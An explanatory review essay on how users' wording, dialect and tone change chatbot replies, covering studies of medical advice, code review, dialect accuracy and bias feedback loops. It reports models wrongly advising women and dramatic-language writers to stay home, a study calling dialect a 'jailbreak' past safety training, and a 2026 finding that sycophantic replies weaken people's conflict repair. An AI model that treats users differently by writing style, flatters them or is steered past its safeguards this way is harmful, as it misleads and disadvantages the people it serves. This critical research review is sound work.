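One rewritten request for help with a cover letter suggests that "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up" the letter, then adds "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?" Few people write to chatbots like this. The researchers found hedges in about 5% of real WildChat prompts written in full sentences and tag questions in 0.7%, so prompts with both must be even rarer.

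The rewriting sometimes changed the request as well. "Let's compose an email together" invites a conversation, and the model's reply opened by offering help and suggesting they start with a basic structure. The measures covered the whole reply, so a chatty opening could make the reply look less formal even if the email itself was just as formal.

The evidence for the link to gender is also uneven. The paper cites two studies of film dialogue, one on *Birds of Prey* and one on *North Country*, for the claim that women use tag questions about twice as often as men. These studies are evidence of how scriptwriters write women. The evidence on hedges is better, since Janzen and colleagues cite analyses of many studies that found gender differences, though these depend on the setting. In their own small collection of coding prompts, women tended to write "can you", which is very different from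 a tag question such as "lovely, isn't it?"

All four models are also several generations old. The study is decent evidence that heavily softened requests got slightly plainer documents in 2024, but much weaker evidence that women get worse documents from chatbots in late 2026.

### Whether plainer text is worse

Van Koevering and Field worry that simpler documents could make women seem less competent at work. That depends on the document. A job application that takes more than 13 years of schooling to read is already dense, and a recruiter with a hundred to read may prefer a simpler one. Simpler writing might be more of a risk in a formal complaint to a landlord's lawyer.

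In one small test in the paper, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own replies, most of them job applications, without being told which prompts had produced them. It rated the two authors equally competent in 67 pairs, favoured the author of the document from the men-associated prompt in 25, and favoured the other author in 11. The results for intelligence were similar, while those for seniority and power were closer to even.

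This gives some support to the worry, but GPT-4's judgments may reflect whatever prejudice made it write the documents differently. No recruiters or managers read the documents. If human readers who did not know about the prompts rated the writers equally, the difference in style would hardly matter.

### Gender cues in programming

Code is easier to judge because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Janzen and colleagues ran 34 of their participants' real programming prompts through several models and found no difference in code quality between direct requests, such as "Fix this", and indirect ones, such as "Can you fix this?"

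They then had 59 people use a chatbot of their choice to write a password checker and repair a faulty function for validating hashtags. Women's and men's solutions passed the tests about equally often and scored about the same on standard measures of code quality.

The difference appeared when other language models reviewed the solutions. They approved women's code in 70.6% of reviews and men's in 62.9% (p = 0.008). The gap was 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models, 4 for OpenAI's, 10 for DeepSeek's and 16 for the Llama models run by the company Groq. Of these four gaps, only the last was statistically significant.

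The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The models wrote 1,067 reviews of only 97 solutions, or about eleven reviews per solution. If a few of the women's solutions happened to be tidier in ways the quality measures missed, that could have affected every review of them, and the analysis would have counted each review as separate evidence.

In a third study, Janzen and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves. The "female" versions asked for code with qualities such as clarity, and the "male" versions asked for qualities such as efficiency. Some versions also introduced the user as Sarah or Jack. Between 54% and 57% of the programs passed their tests, whatever the wording. The "female" prompts produced longer code that was easier to maintain, while the "male" and neutral prompts produced more compact code that scored higher on an automatic style check. But a model that writes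 clearer code when asked for clarity is following instructions, so these differences are little evidence of how models respond to gender.

These studies give no sign that women get code that works less well. The only approval gap favoured women, which is a reason not to assume that every bias favours the same groups. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested identity cues in users' writing and also found mixed results. Models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants than for White ones, but higher salaries for women than for men.

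### Tone and style in medical questions

Bad medical advice can do more harm than a slightly plainer email. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect the advice. They changed the tone, for example by adding uncertain or "colourful" (dramatic) language, the typing, for example by adding typos and extra spaces, and the patient's stated gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine, answered about 200 patients' questions. The researchers recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have something like a lab test.

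The researchers also ran the original messages several times and subtracted the changes that occurred between those runs. The table shows the remaining changes in advice on managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
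| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Average of all nine changes | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The last column covers only the cases where the researchers had reliable answers from clinicians. The 1.0 for typos could be due to chance. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions that patients manage at home, but the 7% in the paper counts changes in both directions. The increase in recommendations for less care was closer to 5 percentage points.

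Colourful language had the largest effect, and the models more often told patients whose messages contained it to stay at home. A language model had added this language, which might have made the symptoms sound different, but dramatic wording should make a careful adviser more cautious. According to MIT News, follow-up work found that the same kinds of changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, which is a good reason to think that the changes left the medical content intact.

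The models were also more likely to wrongly advise women against care. After the researchers added extra spaces, for instance, these errors were about 7% more common for female patients than for male ones. Mistakes in the other direction kept overall accuracy the same, so an audit that reported only accuracy would have missed the harm.

In a separate test, models had to diagnose more than 1,300 cases, in some versions after a conversation with a simulated patient. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every change, even one that only put the text in lower case. Such different changes had oddly similar effects, which looks more like general fragility than a reaction to any particular way of writing. Gourabathina and colleagues also warn against expecting a given change to push the advice in a predictable direction.

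Newer models do better with casual language. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. They separately varied whether the wording was formal or colloquial and whether it suggested high or low health literacy. Questions suggesting low health literacy used fewer medical terms and had less structure. Varying the two separately is useful because casual messages often leave out details too, and earlier audits could not always distinguish the effect of casual wording from that of missing details.

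Another language model rated how much important content the answers left out, from 1 (best) to 5. Colloquial wording made almost no difference (0.003 points). Low-literacy wording made answers worse by 0.12 points, and it made them worse in all five models. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so the problem was missing explanations and next steps.

The effect is real but small. The best and worst of the five models differed by 0.79 points, so a user's choice of model mattered over six times as much as this difference in wording. Still, the people whose wording suggests they know least about medicine got slightly less explanation, even though they would benefit from it most.

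### Dialect

The longest record of bias concerns dialect. Hofmann and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) studied how models judge speakers of African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested the speaker's race. The gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Apparently, that training had taught them to avoid negative stereotypes about a named group without changing how they judged its speech.

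Fleisig and colleagues (2024) studied how ChatGPT replied to different varieties of English. According to *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT answered speakers of African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and Nigerian English in standard English. When Fleisig and colleagues asked it to imitate the user's variety, its replies contained more stereotyping.

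Dialect still affects accuracy. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave several families of models, including GPT-5.5, about 300 problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, worded in both standard English and African American English. Every family did worse on the African American English versions.

One suspected cause of the accuracy gap is the way models split text into tokens. A model may read "building" as one token but "buildin'" as three. Yang found that African American English needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average, so it takes slightly more computation to process. But when Yang forced nine models to read everything letter by letter, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. The way models split words during use therefore can't be the main cause, and the models had instead learned to handle the dialect less well during training.

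Haq and Saldías gave two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the openings of over 2,000 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. The user either stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive") or wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish or standard English. The models refused prompts in dialect less often and gave answers closer to the original Wikipedia text, but these answers had more negative content. They conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safety training.

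Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to respond properly 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. In the rest it evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It evaded 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 times when the instruction was in plain standard English and the user stated no identity. African American English therefore led to fewer evasions than a stated Black identity, but slightly more than standard English. Only Singlish, with 16 evasions, had clearly fewer than standard English.

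These evasions may have little to do with safety. The user had supplied half a sentence, so asking for the rest of the prompt was reasonable. The study used only one fixed instruction for each dialect, and its wording could have made the task more or less clear. The instruction in African American English contained the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which is garbled in any dialect. The rest of each prompt was in standard English, so the experiment tested a single cue rather than a person's way of writing.

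The differences in content were also small. On a measure of similarity to Wikipedia that has a maximum of 1, answers to Singlish prompts scored 0.007 higher than answers to standard English prompts, and answers to African American English prompts scored 0.003 lower. Answers to dialect prompts were also slightly more negative, but the more negative answer was sometimes more informative. For example, when asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models mentioned "legal trouble" to users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity, but told users who wrote in dialect that he had been convicted and had gone to prison.

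This result is compatible with Yang's, because a model can complete a sentence about politics for someone who writes in dialect and still make more mistakes on that person's maths problems.

### Who should do the adapting

A user who suspects that a chatbot responds poorly to the way she writes can change her writing. For a medical question, it makes sense to check the spelling, leave out dramatic language and list the symptoms plainly. This takes a few minutes and may improve the advice.

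No single style always works better. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated somebody's opinion assertively, and recommends hedged language. A patient who writes "maybe it's an allergy" may therefore get a better answer than one who writes "it's an allergy". Live Science describes research in which models accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time when they were written in casual language and 46% of the time when they were written in formal clinical language. Advice to write more confidently and formally could therefore leave some users worse off.

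Adapting also leaves users to make up for the model's weakness. Van Koevering and Field point out that people mostly don't notice their hedges, and that telling women to write more directly would put an unfair burden on them. Software could rewrite the prompts, but users would pay for the extra tokens, and the rewriting might lose details. The people who most need to adapt may also be the least able to, since someone with limited English can't just decide to write without mistakes.

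So changing how they write is good advice for someone with a question today, but it is a poor solution to the wider problem. A company that runs a chatbot can adapt it to different styles of writing once for everyone. Zhang and Yu did this on a small scale when they trained a classifier on several styles of message.

The easiest fix is to give the model a standing instruction. Xu and colleagues told their five models to keep the medical content the same for every user and adapt only the language. The score for missing content improved by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but got slightly worse for DeepSeek. These are averages over all prompts, so they show that answers generally became fuller but don't show whether the gap between high- and low-literacy wording closed.

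Another option is to adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models were more likely to continue a text in standard English even when it had begun in African American English, especially after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Shifting the models' activity in the direction associated with the dialect made them match the dialect more often. This worked about twice as well as the best alternative, and the models' standard English remained largely fluent.

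### Training models to answer in the user's variety

In October 2026, Kou and colleagues proposed building the change into training. They first studied when in training models start answering everyone in standard English. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and compared the replies of ten open model families at each stage of training. Their convergence ratio is 1 if the replies to the dialect and standard versions of a request differ as much as the requests do, and 0 if the replies don't differ.

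For one model, OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for informal language fell from 0.41 before the later stages of training to 0.01 after them. The ratio for British spelling fell from 0.17 to 0.06, and the ratio for African American English fell from only 0.02 to nearly zero. When asked to reply in African American English, though, OLMo still used the dialect's features more than half as often as real speakers do. Commercial chatbots behaved similarly with African American English, but often answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin.

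Kou and colleagues found that training in all ten model families favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, after they adjusted for how likely each reply already was. The replies themselves look even-handed because nearly everyone gets standard English. The preference could reflect the prestige of British English, or it could arise because changing "color" to "colour" is a smaller step than changing a sentence's grammar. The study can't separate these two explanations.

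Their remedy uses preference training, in which a model sees pairs of replies and learns to make the better one more likely. The pairs teach three lessons:

- A user who writes in dialect should get a reply with about as much dialect as the user's own message, rather than a standard one.
- That reply is also better than one with dialect in every sentence.
- A user who writes standard English should get standard English.

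The table compares the results for a small model, OLMo-2-1B, with those from ordinary training and from training on simpler pairs, which teach only the first lesson and do not limit the amount of dialect.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Simpler pairs | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on dialect features not used in training | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| African American English features, relative to the user's rate | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
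| Singlish features, relative to the user's rate | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for users of standard English | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| The same, after a request to answer in standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The new method's main benefit is that it keeps the model from overusing dialect. With the simpler pairs, the model used Singlish features at 2.6 times the user's own rate and inserted dialect into replies to people who had not used any. The new method avoided both problems without making the model worse at following instructions. Its advantage in convergence is smaller than it looks, because the simpler pairs came from an older procedure. When the researchers rebuilt those pairs with the newer procedure, convergence was about as high as with the full method, but the Singlish replies used dialect features at ten times the user's rate.

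The method passed only two of the five tests that Kou and colleagues had set in advance. It used far too little African American English and did not reliably adjust how much dialect it used to match the user. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, it raised convergence by only 0.017, below the pass mark of 0.02, while the simpler pairs raised it by 0.154. The requests were all converted into dialect by rules, so real messages might give different results.

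Even a version that passed every test would address only part of the problem. The training rewards a reply for sounding like the user, not for being correct, so a model could learn to answer in African American English and still make more mistakes with questions in that dialect. Speakers of the dialect may not want such replies either. Those in Basoah's and Finch's studies mostly preferred standard English, and many people in Sandoval's survey wanted to choose for themselves. The failed test in the last row of the table is therefore serious, because users who asked this model for standard English still got some dialect.

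## Whether chatbots pass wording and stereotypes back to users

A chatbot amplifies a user's bias only if a prejudiced request gets a more prejudiced answer and that answer leaves the user more prejudiced than before.

Suppose a manager rates older job applicants 10 points lower than equally qualified younger ones. She asks a chatbot to score some applicants and mentions that her older staff struggle with new software. This remark might lead the chatbot to take, say, 4 more points off the older applicants, and reading those scores might widen her own gap from 10 points to 11. Her bias would then have affected the reply, which in turn increased her bias. If her remark doesn't affect the scores, or she ignores them, her bias stays the same.

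A chatbot can also make users more biased by repeating a stereotype it learned in training. That would be harmful too, but it would also affect unprejudiced users, so it differs from a chatbot repeating a user's own bias back to them.

### From a biased message to a biased reply

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested how a user's bias affects eight models. It covered nine biases, including anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number one sees) and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). Only one of them, favouring one's own group, is a social bias.

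The models responded to two versions of each decision, one neutral and one designed to bring out a bias. The bias score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the second version affected the decision. The table shows the average scores with no earlier message, after a neutral message from a user, and after a message that expressed one of the nine biases.

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
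|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

Weerasekara and colleagues stress that six of the eight models were more biased after a biased message than after no message. But in five of those six, a neutral message raised the score even more, so the user's bias can't explain the increase. It is better to compare the biased message with the neutral one, as in the last two columns. Bias was significantly lower after the biased message in five models and significantly higher only in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers suggest that an openly biased message triggers a resistance that most models acquired in training.

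On average, a message that expressed a particular bias also changed the model's score for that bias about as much as a message that expressed a different one. The planning fallacy may be an exception. In a separate analysis, over-optimistic messages raised over-optimism more than other biased messages did in at least seven of the eight models. The researchers point out that these messages only imply the bias, for example through a deadline that is too short. If that is why they had more effect, a casual assumption about a social group might also affect a model when an open insult would not.

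In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested casual assumptions of this kind over a longer period. They connected six models to memory programs, which store past exchanges and retrieve the relevant ones when the user asks something new. A simulated user then asked each model 100 exam-style questions. Another model had embedded up to 30% of these questions in prejudiced stories, such as a complaint about a group, patronising concern for it, or a stereotype presented as a statistic.

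Every 20 questions, the researchers had the model score people from 0 to 100 on matters such as salary or creditworthiness. The people differed only in their social group. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. For example, it is 5 if two groups average 60 and 70, and zero if their averages are equal.

After 80 questions, 30% of which contained prejudice, the measure had risen by 1.7 to 5.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, depending on the memory program, and by 0.2 to 2.4 points for Claude Haiku 3. It barely changed for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The measure also changed little for a small Llama model, possibly because that model was worse at using anything in its context, prejudiced or not.

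Prejudice about one kind of group often affected the scores for other kinds. When the simulated user expressed only one kind of prejudice, 70% of the changes in other kinds of bias were increases. For example, stories that described poor people as unreliable often went with harsher hiring scores for racial minorities. Prejudice about age, however, tended to reduce the other gaps.

These increases do not always mean that a model adopted the user's prejudice, so the 70% is weaker evidence of spreading prejudice than it looks. The measure registers any gap between groups, whichever group benefits. When Ma and colleagues gave the models a standing instruction to ignore biased memories, some overcompensated in favour of marginalised groups, which also raised the measure. Because the measure is a standard deviation, it can't fall below zero, so if a model starts out treating groups almost equally,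 random changes will raise the figure more often than they lower it.

A more specific remedy, in which a separate model checked each retrieved memory and labeled any that seemed biased, worked better. It cut the rise by 43% to 55% when the checker was a capable model. This fits the idea that models resist bias better when it is explicit.

Both studies used simulated users. In the first, a language model wrote the biased messages, three other models approved them, and the conversation stopped after one exchange. In the second, the simulated user kept expressing prejudice at a fixed rate, whatever the model replied. So the studies show that prejudiced messages can make some models treat groups less equally, but they don't show how often real users send such messages or how the replies affect those users.

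### Words that outlast the conversation

Users pick up a chatbot's wording while talking to it, but they might stop using it when the conversation ends. The best evidence that some words stay with them comes from Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They had GPT models edit thousands of scientific abstracts and noted which words became more common. "Delve" increased the most. They then looked for these words in speech, because a person can paste "delve" into an essay without adopting it.

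The July 2026 version of the paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be mostly unscripted conversation. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use followed almost the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They chose words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and left out words with similar meanings because people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less.

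Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in an average of 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the mix predicted. For example, a gap of that size would mean that the word appeared in 3.6% of a month's episodes when the prediction was 2.5%. The researchers repeated the procedure for 100 words that ChatGPT should not have affected, and none departed from its prediction as sharply as "delve" did.

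"Delve" exceeded its predicted frequency by just over 30% in education and business podcasts, but by only 9% in a sample across all subjects. In sports podcasts, it became slightly less common than predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common after its release and 8 became less common. The change was statistically credible for 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases.

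Use of "delve" later fell. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, it was 15% below its predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. Newer models had largely stopped using the word. GPT-3.5 had raised the odds of "delve" appearing in an abstract about 380-fold and GPT-4o about 40-fold, while GPT-5 made it slightly rarer than in the originals. Yakura and colleagues think speakers also began to avoid words that made them sound like a chatbot. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their predicted levels.

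If listeners do associate such words with AI, they could form a new prejudice against people who use them. Yakura and colleagues warn that people may take the words as a sign of low skill or careless use of AI. Someone who learned formal English with a chatbot's help might pick up the words without knowing that others associate them with AI. Yakura and colleagues did not test whether listeners judge such speakers more harshly.

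The podcasts also don't show who had used ChatGPT. A host may have picked up "delve" from a colleague or from an article that a chatbot helped to write. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early rise in words such as "significant" in both abstracts and talks at machine-learning conferences. Talks are weaker evidence than unscripted podcasts, because speakers often prepare them from written text.

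Yakura and colleagues tested a chatbot's direct effect on people's wording in an experiment whose plan they had published beforehand. In each of 12 rounds, a chatbot described a picture in writing, and the participant picked it out from six and then described it aloud. For each participant, the chatbot used only one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". The analysis covered 496 people.

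During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

The word each participant saw was chosen at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. It is less clear how long the difference lasts, since three minutes is a short time. Participants were also describing the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so some may have kept using words they thought belonged to the game. In a final task, they chose which of two words they preferred for a picture, and they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. This result is less likely to be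 explained by the game, but the effect is also much smaller, since 50% would mean no preference.

The main effect is about as large as the one other researchers have found between people, so chatbots may not influence a person's vocabulary any more than another person would. But chatbots are unusual in that millions of people use one company's model at once and can all pick up the same word from it.

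### From a biased reply to a biased user

Adopting a chatbot's wording, such as "mug" instead of "cup", is different from adopting a prejudice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether AI can pass on a bias, starting with a task that did not involve social groups. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They chose "more sad" 53% of the time, although it was the right answer for only half of the sets.

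The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. Another 50 people, who had shown no overall bias beforehand, then judged 300 sets. They saw the program's answer for each set only after giving their own, so they could not simply copy it. By the last 50 sets, they were choosing "more sad" 61% of the time.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's did not become more biased. Another group saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person, and by the end chose "more sad" 55% of the time. So the program had more influence than other people did, partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people knew it was an AI.

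The program exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a slight tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced the tilt exactly. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it labelled every set "more sad", presumably because the tilt was the only pattern it could use.

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot studied a social stereotype. They had Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, produce portraits of financial managers, and 85% showed White men. Before and after seeing some of these portraits, participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead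 of the portraits, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

This is good evidence that biased AI output can change a social judgement, at least for a few minutes. But participants were asked who was likely to hold the job, not who would be good at it, so they may have treated the portraits as information about financial managers without coming to think less of anyone else. That would still matter if they later had to guess which person in a meeting was in charge.

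When participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, an accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People may therefore misjudge how much a biased chatbot has affected them.

None of these experiments involved a conversation or measured anyone's language. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, did both, but they studied political opinions rather than social stereotypes. Participants researched a controversial subject, such as universal health care or federal funding for cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement, and then wrote a short essay. In the first experiment, 115 people used either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot, both drawing on the same balanced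 collection of articles. The chatbot users asked more one-sided questions.

The replies may not have caused this. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which people phrased their requests at greater length when they searched by conversation. A full sentence, such as "Why does universal health care save money?", has more room for a slant than "universal health care cost". The second experiment, with 213 people, is better evidence about the effect of the replies because it compared chatbots with different opinions. Users asked more one-sided questions when the chatbot shared their view. This is close to a loop, since a one-sided question can easily bring another one-sided answer, but the researchers had set the chatbot's opinion in advance, so users' questions did not create its slant.

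AI can also influence opinions when it helps people write. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which a writing assistant favoured one side of an issue. Participants' texts moved towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards.

Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect on gender bias. They had 231 people write reviews of business plans in German. Some got no help, some got advice from a conventional program, and others could accept sentences suggested by one of three language models. The amount of gender bias in the reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

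This is probably because there was little bias to pass on. One of the models, GPT-2, strongly associated men with careers in its internal representation of words, but neither its suggested sentences nor those from the other models showed significant bias. Most participants reviewed a plan about ski instruction, which gave them few occasions to stereotype anyone. Wambsganss and colleagues note that a medical case might have given a different result, because German has separate words for male and female doctors.

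The study could also have missed a real effect. The online groups had only 40 to 50 people each, enough to detect only a fairly large difference. The main measure checked whether words appeared more often near male or female terms and then averaged the results. A review that called men decisive and women caring could score close to zero, because the two associations would cancel out.

Hiring experiments provide stronger evidence that people adopt a model's prejudice. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes experiments by Wilson and others in which participants chose between job candidates with advice from a biased system. When the bias was moderate, participants favoured the same racial group as the system, and almost as strongly. They resisted only when the bias was extreme. These experiments measured decisions rather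 than language, and people who follow biased advice may not keep the prejudice once the advice stops.

### Whether curtness carries over to people

Another worry is that people who get used to being curt with chatbots will become curt with each other. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits formed with language models "do not stay on-screen", though they present the wider effects on behaviour as a possibility.

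In August 2026, several reports made stronger claims. A University of Birmingham press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, says that research "has found" that dealing with humanlike robots can reshape how consumers see themselves. The paper behind it, by Ozturkcan and others in the journal *AI & Society*, is entirely theoretical and includes no tests on people, as Nield (2026) explains in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*.

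The paper is more concerned with predictability than with curtness. It proposes that people gradually drop their quirks and become more predictable because AI systems respond best to that. According to Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), the researchers suggest testing this by measuring whether people express themselves more clearly and consistently over repeated conversations with AI. One of them, Inci Toral-Manson, sees early signs in the way people talk to voice assistants and write job applications for screening software. But in these cases people are adapting to a machine while they are using it. Toral-Manson also mentions writers who avoid certain words so that nobody will mistake them for a chatbot.

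Imitating chatbots is unlikely to make people curt, since copying their full, polite sentences would make people wordier and more courteous. Curtness would have to spread through habit, as when someone who types "shorter" to a chatbot many times a day eventually types it to a colleague.

There is some reason to doubt that people often carry their chatbot style over to conversations with other people. The newscasters Bell studied changed their style with the station, and most people can write differently to a friend and to a bank. Users who leave out "please" because it is pointless with a machine have no reason to leave it out with a person. Individual words are probably more likely to carry over, because people choose them with less thought. Yakura's participants kept using the chatbot's words when they later described pictures for a human.

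The nearest evidence concerns how people treat each other rather than how they write. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science*, in which Cheng and others reported that flattering, overly agreeable replies from AI can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. The cause in that study was what the chatbot said, not how curtly the user had written.

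Watching others mistreat machines may also affect how people behave. *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* (Willing, 2025) reports on research into customers who see somebody mistreat a service robot. These customers may come to see the behaviour as normal, or they may respond with empathy. If watching someone be rude to a chatbot has a similar effect, it could make some people ruder and others kinder, and an average might hide both changes.

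A direct test would randomly assign people to use one of two chatbots for several weeks, one that works well with terse commands and one that asks for full, courteous requests. Researchers could then compare the messages each group sends to colleagues with those it sent before the trial.

### Whether anyone has shown the whole loop

The studies differ in whether people talked to a chatbot, whether the researchers measured people's own language, and whether the bias concerned social groups.

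| Study | Influence tested | Conversation | People's language measured | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weerasekara and colleagues | User's bias on the model | Simulated | No | One of nine biases |
| Ma and colleagues | User's bias on the model | Simulated | No | Yes |
| Yakura and colleagues, podcasts | ChatGPT on speakers | Not observed | Yes | No |
| Yakura and colleagues, experiment | Chatbot on speakers | Yes | Yes | No |
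| Glickman and Sharot | AI on people's judgements | No | No | In the portrait experiment |
| Sharma and colleagues | Chatbot on users' questions | Yes | Yes | No, political opinion |
| Wambsganss and colleagues | Suggestions on people's writing | No | Yes | Yes, but no effect found |

It is well established that chatbots influence the words their users choose, at least in the short term. There is also good evidence that biased AI can change people's judgements, including those about social groups. It is less clear how a user's prejudice affects the chatbot's reply. The effect varies a lot between models, and open prejudice may even make the reply less biased.

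None of these studies traced a social bias from a user's message to a chatbot's reply and back to the same user. Glickman and Sharot came closest in the face experiment, where a program trained on 5,000 human judgements amplified a small bias in them and passed it on to new people. But those people had not supplied the original bias, and the program got it from training, not from a user's message. The portrait experiment did concern a social stereotype, but nothing the participants thought or wrote affected the pictures.

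Marin-Llobet and colleagues nevertheless write that people adopting a model's biases "closes a vicious loop". They mean a slower loop, in which biased advice leads to biased decisions, and records of those decisions help train the next model. Each step is plausible, and separate studies support some of them, but the hiring experiments that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite cover only the step from advice to decision. Dohnány et al. propose a loop within conversations, in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases reinforce each other, but their theory concerns harmful beliefs in vulnerable users, not prejudice against social groups.

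An experiment could test the whole loop, from user to chatbot and back, by measuring people's views of a social group before and after they discuss a related task with a chatbot. For a randomly chosen half, software would remove any prejudice from each message before it reached the chatbot. If the other half became more prejudiced, and more so than the people whose messages were filtered, this would indicate that the chatbot had passed their own prejudice back to them.
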